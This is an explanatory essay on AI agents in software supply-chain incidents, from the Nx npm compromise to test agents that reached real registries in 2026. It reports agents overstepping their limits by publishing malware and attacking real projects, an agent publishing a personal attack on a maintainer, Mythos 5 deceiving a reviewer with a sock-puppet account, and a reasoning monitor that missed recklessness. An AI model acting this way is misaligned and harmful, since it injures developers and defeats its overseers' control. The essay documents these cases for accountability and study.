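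Khan's post may have helped the attacker. Gooding (2025), in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, observes that a public warning creates pressure for a quick fix, but that Khan's also explained how to steal an npm token. A private report would have been safer for Nx's users. However, Nx's repository had no instructions for reporting flaws privately until after the attack, although Nx already had an email address for such reports.

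### Four hours on npm

The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported the problem on GitHub two hours later, but nobody on the team noticed until 9:58. npm removed most of the malicious versions at 10:44, so they were available for a little over four hours. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) gives 5 hours and 20 minutes, which seems to run until the remaining publishing access was revoked. Two less prominent packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, stayed up until the next morning, for almost twelve hours.

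Recent genuine releases of Nx came with signed provenance linking each package to the workflow that built it, but the malicious releases had none. The team therefore knew that the malicious packages had not come through its own build workflow, and it worked backwards from the stolen token to find out how they had been published. Strumpflohner also says that Nx detected the attack through the missing provenance, but according to the advisory's timeline, users detected it. npm installs packages whether or not they have provenance, so its absence protected only people who checked for it.

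### What the attack cost, and whom

The malware ran only on Linux and macOS, as soon as npm installed the package. It collected GitHub and npm tokens, login keys, settings files and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted them to a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. If the victim had a command-line agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, the malware launched it with its permission checks switched off and a prompt to list files worth stealing. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that this worked in hundreds of cases, though the AI companies' safeguards sometimes prevented it.

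Some victims did not use Nx in any of their projects but had the Nx Console extension in their code editor. Opening the editor was enough to expose them, because the extension installed the newest version of Nx to check its version number.

GitHub disabled the public repositories on the morning of 27 August, after about eight hours. Wiz found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens in the leaked data, along with dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials and roughly 20,000 other files. GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* reports 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

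Somebody then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. By 29 August Wiz had counted over 400 affected users and organisations and over 5,500 repositories. SecurityWeek reported later Wiz figures of 480 accounts, about 300 of them belonging to organisations, and more than 6,700 repositories. One organisation had over 700 repositories exposed. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories, containing 82,901 further secrets. The two companies may have counted differently or over different periods, so 6,700 is best treated as a minimum. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes a third, later round of publication.

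At least one group, which researchers call UNC6426, also used a stolen token to break into a company. According to Malpedia's *UNC6426*, the attackers took a developer's GitHub token through the Nx compromise. The company's Amazon cloud account trusted its GitHub workflows, which let the attackers make themselves administrators in under 72 hours. They copied files and destroyed data.

Nx spent days on the clean-up and rebuilt its publishing process, but most of the burden fell on its users and their employers, who had to replace every credential the malware might have read. Nx offered to help them find out what had been stolen from them. Neither the post-mortem nor the advisory mentions compensation.

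### Who wrote the Nx workflow, and who approved it

Pull request 32458 introduced the flawed workflow. GitLab's *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c* (2025) lists the pull request among its references, and Nx's release notes, copied in NewReleases' *21.5.0-beta.2* (2025), describe it as adding a workflow to validate titles. *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, a post on a developer's personal blog, reports that the pull request carried the note "Generated with Claude Code". Snyk added on 1 September that the contribution "is estimated to have been generated by Claude Code", but did not explain the estimate.

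That is fairly good evidence, because a developer has little reason to add such a note to work they did by hand. The pull request had a single small purpose, so the note probably covers the faulty lines. The note cannot show what the operator asked for, whether they edited the result, or how carefully they read it.

Neither of Nx's accounts mentions an agent's role in writing the workflow. The advisory says only that "the team merged a PR" that introduced it. Strumpflohner says that every pull request to Nx needs an explicit review from at least one owner of the affected code. If the team followed that rule, at least one reviewer approved the workflow and missed two flaws, its trigger and its unsafe handling of the pull request title. The post-mortem says in general terms that reviews "might miss important parts", but not who reviewed this pull request or what they checked.

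Nx answered for the code in unusual detail, and Gooding calls its response close to a gold standard. But its explanation starts at a point when the flaw already existed.

### The Snowflake connector

Ten months later another company merged almost the same mistake. Snowflake sells a data storage and analysis service, which other programs can use through its open-source .NET connector library. On 18 June 2026 Snowflake merged a change to a workflow that passed new GitHub issues (problem reports) to Jira, where the company tracks its work. The workflow had previously put each issue's title in a variable, which the shell treats as plain text. The new version inserted the title directly into a command. It tried to neutralise dangerous characters, but only after GitHub had inserted the title, which was too late. A condition that seemed to limit who could trigger the workflow checked a property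 that issues do not have, so it let everyone through.

Wiz, which Google now owns, found the flaw on 23 June with Red Agent, an AI agent that searches for security holes. Red Agent's first attempt to exploit the flaw failed, but it corrected the command without human help and obtained a Jira token that could read Snowflake's engineering, compliance and bug bounty records. Wiz was working under Snowflake's programme for reporting flaws. Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day and said its investigation "found no evidence of unauthorized access" by anyone else. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* points out that Snowflake's audit logs are not public, so the only evidence for this account is what the two companies have said. As at Nx, the flaw was in the project's automation, and no release of the connector contained it.

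On 17 August, Wiz blamed the flaw on Copilot Autofix, a GitHub AI tool that proposes fixes for security problems, in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026). The merged commit listed Copilot Autofix as a co-author. But when a project squashes a pull request, GitHub combines all its commits into one and credits everyone who worked on any of them. A reader called vultour pointed out on a programmers' forum that Copilot appeared on only one of the original commits. The Next Web reports that this commit changed a different file and that the unsafe lines were in a commit of 25 August 2025 that GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer.

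Nagli conceded the point the same day and amended the post to say that it was unclear whether AI had assisted with the change. The available evidence probably can't settle the question. GitHub attributes the lines to a human, but the engineer may have typed them or accepted them from an assistant that leaves no trace. vultour also noticed that none of the original commits seemed to remove the safe variables, although they were missing from the merged version.

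We therefore know less about who wrote Snowflake's flaw than about who wrote Nx's, even though the Snowflake commit has a more formal record of authorship. The public accounts do not name whoever approved the merge. The consequences were small and fell on Snowflake, which had to do a day's urgent work and replace a Jira token. They were small partly by luck, because the exposed token could read internal records but could not publish packages, and the first party known to have exploited the flaw reported it privately.

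### What a clean AI review proves

Wiz kept one part of its claim. Its technology chief, Ami Luttwak, told ITPro (*Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*) that Copilot had not written the vulnerable lines, but that GitHub Advanced Security, which he described as an AI code scanner, had scanned them and missed the problem. GitHub says Copilot Autofix neither wrote nor reviewed the lines. The Next Web concludes that one of the companies must be wrong.

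Both could be right, at least about Luttwak's version. Advanced Security is GitHub's wider set of security tools, including scanners that raise alerts. Autofix proposes repairs only after an alert. A scanner could have examined the workflow without raising one, leaving Autofix nothing to repair. Outsiders can't check this because only GitHub has the relevant logs.

A clean result from an AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence that anyone or anything examined the code. A person's approval on GitHub at least identifies someone who can explain what they looked at. A scan would be comparably useful only if its record showed which tool ran, which version of which files it checked, and what kinds of flaw it could detect. Nx had a similar experience with CodeQL, GitHub's conventional scanner. The team switched it on minutes after removing the workflow, and it reported no critical vulnerabilities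 two days before the theft. It had presumably scanned the main branch, where that was true.

Asked about AI patches that introduce a new flaw, GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira said in an interview that the company was accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide what to merge (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI*). According to Wiz, the fault at Snowflake was a missed warning, and the interview does not cover who is accountable for missed warnings. Oliveira also said that the newest version of Autofix re-runs GitHub's detection tools and the project's tests on each fix. This should show whether the original problem is gone, but a new flaw that those tools cannot recognise would again go undetected.

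Nx has since added its own AI review. Tessl's *review-pr* describes a routine for Nx's repository in which AI reviewers, one of which is assigned to security, examine a pull request in an isolated environment. The routine saves a draft on the maintainer's computer and never posts it. This sensibly leaves a person to decide what to do with the findings, but if they post nothing, the public record will not show that the review took place.

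### Does it matter that an agent wrote it?

People made this mistake before agents did. Snyk compares Nx with the AI library Ultralytics, which attackers exploited with the same kind of injection in December 2024, before Claude Code was on sale. GitHub published guidance against the pattern in July 2025. If GitHub's attribution is right, the Snowflake engineer committed the unsafe lines a month later, on the day between the theft of Nx's token and the first malicious release. StepSecurity describes attacks in early 2026 on other projects whose workflows had similar flaws, but doesn't show whether people or agents wrote those workflows.

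The new workflow was only one cause of the damage at Nx. People had already left in place the old write permissions, a publishing workflow that a program could start, and a long-lived npm token. People also removed the flaw from one branch and forgot the others. An equally careless workflow written by hand would have had the same result.

However, thousands of operators may ask the same model for the same small workflow, and if the model tends to produce an unsafe version, the same vulnerability will appear in many projects at once. Attackers can then search for it automatically, as Red Agent searched Snowflake's repositories. Using an agent may also remove a chance to catch the error, because a developer who writes such a workflow by hand has to choose a trigger and may come across GitHub's warning while looking it up. A developer who asks an agent for a title check may never learn that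 pull_request_target exists. Still, developers were copying workflows from each other without reading the documentation long before they had agents.

How much weight this deserves depends on how often agents make the mistake, which we can't estimate from two incidents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found similar bug rates for agents and people, which is some evidence that agents aren't especially careless, but a general bug rate is weak evidence about security flaws in build workflows. A better test would give agents and developers the same task, such as writing a title check, and count how many of the results an outsider could exploit.

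Counting flaws in existing repositories is hard because the labels showing who wrote the code are unreliable. A study that sorted commits by their co-author lines would have wrongly attributed Snowflake's flaw to Copilot. It would also count most of Codex's mistakes as human, because Codex rarely leaves such a line.

The Nx team merged the faulty lines, so it was accountable to users for them regardless of who wrote them. The agent's role matters more for preventing similar cases. An AI company that knows its agent writes unsafe workflows can correct the agent for every operator at once, whereas thousands of developers have to learn about pull_request_target individually. But the company has to learn of the failures first. Nx's post-mortem lists changes to tokens, permissions and approvals, but none to how the team uses agents or reviews agent-written code.

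## Agents that contributed under human-looking names in February 2026

Nx merged code from a GitHub account called Kai Gritun less than six months after an attacker stole Nx's npm token. An AI agent ran the account, but the profile did not mention this. Nx was getting about 8.7 million downloads a week, according to Socket, a company that sells tools for checking dependencies. In the same two weeks, another agent, called MJ Rathbun, offered a patch to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. When a maintainer refused the patch, the agent published an attack on him.

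### Kai Gritun's hundred pull requests

The Kai Gritun account was created on 1 February 2026. Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* reports that it opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories within two weeks. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the pull requests led to 23 commits in 22 projects. Nx and Unicorn, a plugin for the JavaScript checking tool ESLint, both accepted code from the agent. CSO Online also lists the command-line library Clack and Cloudflare's workers-sdk, but its list includes both merged changes and changes that maintainers were still considering.

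The merged code seems to have been sound. It passed human review and is not known to have harmed anyone, and even Socket, which raised the alarm, acknowledged that the code had improved the projects.

Gooding found that the agent did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI. Nolan Lawson, who works for Socket and maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, found out only because the agent emailed him. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to work on PouchDB's open issues, starting small "to prove quality". It also cited six or more merged pull requests on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent. That is hard to reconcile with the count of 23 commits in 22 projects, which allows at most two commits in any one project, so either the agent exaggerated or the count is incomplete.

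GitHub's record therefore shows which account proposed each change and which account merged it, but not that an agent was involved or who had set it running. CSO Online does not identify the operator either, but it reports that Kai Gritun advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw. Socket infers that the agent was "reputation farming", which means collecting merged contributions to well-known projects in order to look trustworthy. A wish to attract customers would be enough to explain the activity. Socket sells protection against malicious packages, so it has a commercial interest in the more alarming reading, but it did not claim to know that this agent had malicious instructions, and it called that question "almost beside the point".

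### The patch that matplotlib refused

The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. On 10 February it opened a pull request that replaced some uses of one array function with a faster equivalent. According to the pull request, the change would cut the time per call by 24% to 36%, or less than nine microseconds. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves a copy of the pull request.

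*First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, describes how the agent made the change. The agent first ran a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function in 20 files. The project's automated tests failed almost at once, because the replacement does not work when the arrays have different numbers of dimensions. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed.

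Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. He gives two reasons in his series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners. He had found the speed-up himself and spent longer measuring it and writing it up than the change itself would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from making it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

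One reader of the post found this contradictory, arguing that a beginner would also have been annoyed to do the work and have it refused. The reader said Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on technical grounds. Another reader answered that a beginner would at least have learned something from the feedback. The first reader may be right that a technical reason would have avoided the quarrel, but the maintainers seem to have reached their technical verdict only in later discussion, so Shambaugh probably could not have cited it at the time.

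By 11 February the agent had published a roughly 1,100-word article about Shambaugh on its blog. Willison (2026), in a note also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, records that the agent posted a link in the pull request with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder". The article accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy and presented the refusal as discrimination. It drew on research into him and contained factual errors. The agent later published an apology, but the article stayed online.

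The attack hurt Shambaugh, although it did not get the code merged. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his post or the full GitHub discussion. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

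Shambaugh described the episode as an attempt to bully a way into widely used software by damaging a maintainer's reputation. Apparently invented users had put similar pressure on Lasse Collin to share control of xz, but somebody had to keep up those characters for weeks. MJ Rathbun produced a researched, personal attack by the day after it opened its pull request, with almost no effort from its operator. Matplotlib has several maintainers who could discuss the patch and stand by the refusal. A lone maintainer, as Collin was for years, might find it easier to merge a doubtful patch than to face such an attack, or might stop reviewing strangers' code altogether.

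### What the operator said about supervision

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement in the last of his four posts. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its job was to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to schedule its own reminders, check GitHub for replies and write a blog, so that they could read what it was doing without getting messages from it.

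The operator said they supervised the agent very little. Most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the article before it went up. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently a slip for "did not".) When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional". They didn't explain why they had left it running for another six days.

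OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file, the "soul" document, which both the operator and the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added. Nothing in the file called for attacks on anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was.

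Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no autonomous agent and a person was pretending to be one. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cited an unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity that included the pull request, the attack and the apology, and long articles that appeared too fast for a person to have written them. The operator's statement also had spelling mistakes and a distinct voice that the agent's posts lacked.

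This is good evidence that an AI wrote the article, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. Willison thought the article looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce by itself, but pointed out that it is also trivial to prompt an agent to do such things. A one-line instruction from the operator would have left the same public trace. The messages between the operator and the agent would settle the matter, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub. None of the AI companies whose models the agent used would have had all the messages either, because the operator switched between several providers to prevent that.

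The operator is responsible whichever version is true. Someone who tells an agent to reply to critics without asking first removes the step at which a person would have read the article. The software company madewithlove argues on its blog that such cases should be judged by whether the operator took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, rather than by intent. The operator's own statement is fairly strong evidence that they did not take such steps. An essay in Undark (2026) against granting AI systems legal personhood uses the term "responsibility laundering" for the excuse that the bot did it. The operator came close to making that excuse when they said they did not know why MJ Rathbun had decided to post the article.

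The operator has faced no publicly known consequences. Shambaugh found clues to their location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record.

### Two weeks against two years

Jia Tan worked on xz for 14 months before getting the right to merge code, whereas Kai Gritun had code in 22 projects within about two weeks. Socket concluded that an attacker could now build a reputation like Jia Tan's in far less time.

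A list of merged contributions used to be evidence of months of a person's work. An agent can now produce such a list in two weeks, so it deserves much less weight.

But Jia Tan did sustained work on one project, xz, and got to know its maintainer, Collin, while Kai Gritun made about one small contribution to each of many projects. No project is known to have given Kai Gritun the right to merge code or publish releases. Much of the delay at xz also came from Collin, and an agent that writes patches faster can't make a cautious maintainer trust it sooner.

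Agents let an attacker seek maintainers' trust in many projects at once with little effort. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account had to choose a few projects and put years into them. Someone with an agent could send helpful fixes to a hundred projects for two years, and would need only one overworked maintainer to offer a share of control. Eugene Neelou of the security company Wallarm told CSO Online that projects relying on informal trust and maintainers' intuition will struggle once software can automate both contribution and reputation.

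None of this shows what Kai Gritun's operator wanted. An honest consultant looking for clients and a patient attacker would both begin with small, correct fixes, and the first two weeks of their records could look the same. Concealment is also weak evidence of intent, because an operator may hide an agent only to keep its work from being refused unread. Openness does not prove good faith either. In late February, an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent, ran its own code in five of the seven repositories it targeted, according to InfoQ (2026).

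### Useful patches with nobody to ask

It is hard to see whom a correct patch harms. Reviewers read Kai Gritun's merged changes and found them good enough, and the projects' users got slightly better software. Projects have long accepted fixes from pseudonymous people who never come back. On this view, MJ Rathbun's slogan about judging the code was right, whatever one thinks of the article it came with.

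The defence leaves out the reviewers' time. Roughly 80 of Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests had not led to a commit when CSO Online reported the figures, but each still needed a reviewer's attention. The defence also assumes that a patch is finished once a project merges it. Code that looks correct in February may fail in June when another part of the program changes, and the maintainers will then want to ask why the author wrote it that way. A reviewer at Nx could have written to the Kai Gritun account, but would not have known that an agent might answer or that there was an operator to ask about the code.

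This matters less for a three-line fix, which a reviewer who fully understands it can repair later without its author, than for a large mechanical change. MJ Rathbun's first attempt repeated one misunderstanding about arrays across 20 files, and matplotlib's tests happened to catch it. If an agent made a similar mistake in 22 projects and the tests missed it, the first project to notice would have no particular reason to warn the others. The audit that followed the Minnesota experiment was possible because the university's commits were all in one project and came from an institution that the auditors could name. Nobody is responsible for doing such an audit across 22 unrelated projects, though someone could still find the agent's other contributions through its GitHub account if the account stays up.

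madewithlove suggests that labelling would remove most of the damage agents do, since people give less weight to a bot's opinions. The matplotlib case offers only limited support for this. MJ Rathbun's website did identify it as an OpenClaw agent, which is how Shambaugh knew to apply the project's policy. Yet many readers still took its side, and the label did nothing to reveal who was running it. A maintainer needs the label to decide how closely to review a patch, but needs the operator to get the agent stopped.

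In a later case from 2026, the maintainers knew who was running the agents. Effect's *Astra vs. The Boys* describes how Kit Langton, a developer the team knew well, set agents to look for bugs in Effect, an open-source TypeScript library. The agents opened 207 pull requests in three days, twice as many as Kai Gritun had in two weeks, and used up the project's allowance of machine time on GitHub. One maintainer had already asked Langton not to send a hundred pull requests a day, and he had responded by giving his agent a target of 99. Because the maintainers knew him, they could complain to him directly, but they still had just as much to review.

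## Test agents that reached public registries and projects in 2026

MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, and nobody has publicly identified Kai Gritun's. In three other incidents that came to light in 2026, the operators were large organisations: Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and, almost certainly, OpenAI. Agents they were testing or using in-house flooded RubyGems with packages, published malware on PyPI and offered malicious code to a project on GitHub. No widely used library is known to have merged any of it. The incidents matter because these operators could look up what their agents had done and tell the people affected, though one apparently did neither for four months.

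### Two thousand packages on RubyGems

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems on 11 and 12 May 2026. The registry's team closed new sign-ups on 12 May, and a member of its security team called the flood a "major malicious attack". The next day the team reported that the flood had stopped and that they had removed more than 500 malicious packages. New users could not open accounts to publish Ruby libraries until the team reopened sign-ups on 16 May.

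Many of the packages fetched web pages indirectly. RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, ran code that the agents had put in them, and that code collected documents from the websites of British local councils. The documents were publicly available online, so the security companies that studied the attack in May could not work out its purpose. In a code comment, one agent had described its code as a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark, a London borough.

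With other, more dangerous packages, the agents tried to exploit a then-unknown flaw in the RubyGems server to steal users' API keys, which serve the same purpose as the npm token stolen from Nx. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later, after someone discovered it independently. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had obtained any keys. With the right key, an agent could have published a new version of somebody else's library.

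### How outsiders traced the packages to OpenAI

Kitts and colleagues published their findings on 11 September, four months after the flood. They had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning and worked from the public packages. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, 15 gave "oai" as the author, and one listed a contact email beginning with "openai". An AI-text detector classed the packages they tested as entirely AI-generated.

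That evidence isn't conclusive, because even a perfect detector could not show whose agents had written the code, and anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have put "oai" in a package's name. Willison (2026), in a note also called *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more persuaded by a resemblance to another incident, in which agents had gathered similar documents by similar tricks on disused public wikis. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The wiki incident became public only in September, so a forger in May would have had to imitate an incident that outsiders did not yet know about. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the RubyGems agents were OpenAI's.

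OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. In that reply, OpenAI described what the agents were meant to do and did not deny that they were its own. The company was still investigating on 15 September, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

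According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible for the attack. Willison could think of two explanations and considered both bad. Either OpenAI had failed to find the attack in its own logs, even though two similar incidents had given it reason to look, or it had found the attack and chosen not to tell RubyGems.

Because of the delay, the RubyGems team also didn't know who was running the agents, so it couldn't ask OpenAI to switch them off. The agents published five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June. The "oai" names had been visible since 8 May, but only OpenAI could have confirmed what they meant.

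### A malicious package on PyPI

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking two days later whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review. By the second day it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

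In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercise.

The model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package. PyPI had no package of that name, so the model published a malicious one under that name and waited for the fictional staff to install it. PyPI, like npm and RubyGems, lets account holders publish packages without review.

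PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real computers had installed and run it. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its login credentials to the model, which used them to get into the vendor's live database. Few ordinary developers would have had reason to install such a new package, which probably limited the damage.

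PyPI could tell that the package was malicious, but it had no obvious way of knowing that it came from a test. That information was in Anthropic's transcripts, which record each step a model takes and the reasoning it writes down. Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. It reached two of them, neither of which had noticed the break-in. It also notified PyPI, and published its account on 30 July without naming the victims.

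The review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic took at least half a year to tell the victims. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious. By September it had notified everyone affected.

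### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It reasoned that the models had been misinformed about their internet access, mistook real systems for part of the exercise, and attacked them as the exercise required. In September, it withdrew this explanation, at least for Mythos 5, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model had said it believed.

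The new assessment relied partly on replays, in which researchers showed each output Mythos 5 had seen during the run, without any context, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of these outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but it interpreted the same evidence differently once it was pursuing a plan.

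Early in the run, the model wrote that uploading the package would be unacceptable if the registry were real, then concluded that the registry was probably simulated. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account and at one stage looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which should also have made it doubt that conclusion. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning biased and its willingness to press on despite possible harm reckless. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

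The change affects who should answer for the PyPI package. If the main fault was the open connection, Anthropic and Irregular share it as the organisations that ran and built the test. If the model was also reckless, Anthropic must also answer for it as the AI company, and other operators of the same model have reason to worry. For this reason, an operator's account of its own incident, written within a week, deserves some caution. Anthropic did, however, correct its account in public and publish the transcript so that others could check.

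Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. An operator can therefore keep a complete record of an attack and still fail to find it. Anthropic says that its newer monitors, which watch runs as they happen and can block actions, reliably catch this behaviour.

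### The pull request to myNetwork

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident in the same week. To compare two simulated networks built for practising cyberattacks, it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

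AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which they needed to download tools. It had also switched off the filters that AI companies use to block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do without them. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or not to deceive people. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very difficult or impossible to complete within the rules, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty instructions were not the whole cause.

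In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to break into the simulated network by permitted means. It noticed that a machine there contacted GitHub and wrongly concluded that the machine downloaded software from a real open-source project called myNetwork. It then submitted a pull request containing malware to myNetwork. It also emailed the project's developer malicious attachments or links, and hid instructions for the developer's AI coding agent in another of the developer's projects.

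A bystander, 24-year-old University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer in the pull request's public discussion, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent argued with him, claimed that the malicious code was left over from private testing, and used a second account to vouch for the change as a supposedly independent user. Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion when what seemed to be two people disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

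The agent kept trying after the refusal. The whole attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Anthropic's report, as quoted in Deutscher's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026), states that the run ended because the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process, while it was still pressing for approval.

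The false supporter resembles the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin over xz, but Mythos 5 invented this one during a single run that nobody was watching. Demir's doubts suggest that the method can work even on a careful reader. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI learned of the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff found the pull request quickly, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It published its report on 4 August without naming the project or Demir.

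Some of the agents had also shared GitHub accounts. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A maintainer who traced two comments to one account could have been dealing with two agents. Only AISI could tell which agent had posted each comment, because it had records of each run.

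### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis on 23 October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. On a long task, an agent periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let the run continue with simulated websites.

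With about four additions, the model was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

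Anthropic had found Mythos 5 somewhat easier to stop in its replays of the PyPI incident. When the target was plainly described in the latest output as a live machine on the public internet, the model always gave up its original way of publishing the package, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way instead.

The position of the warning may explain some of the difference. In a further test, Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suggests that a model's own recent actions give it a kind of "momentum", because they imply that somebody has approved its course. AISI's additions were in a summary of past work, so they may have had less effect than a new message. Either way, an operator who gives an agent its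 rules at the start of a 34-hour run can't assume it will still follow them at the end.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the July attack was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and each of the other four in 1% or less. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reason it gave for holding back was a practical obstacle, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

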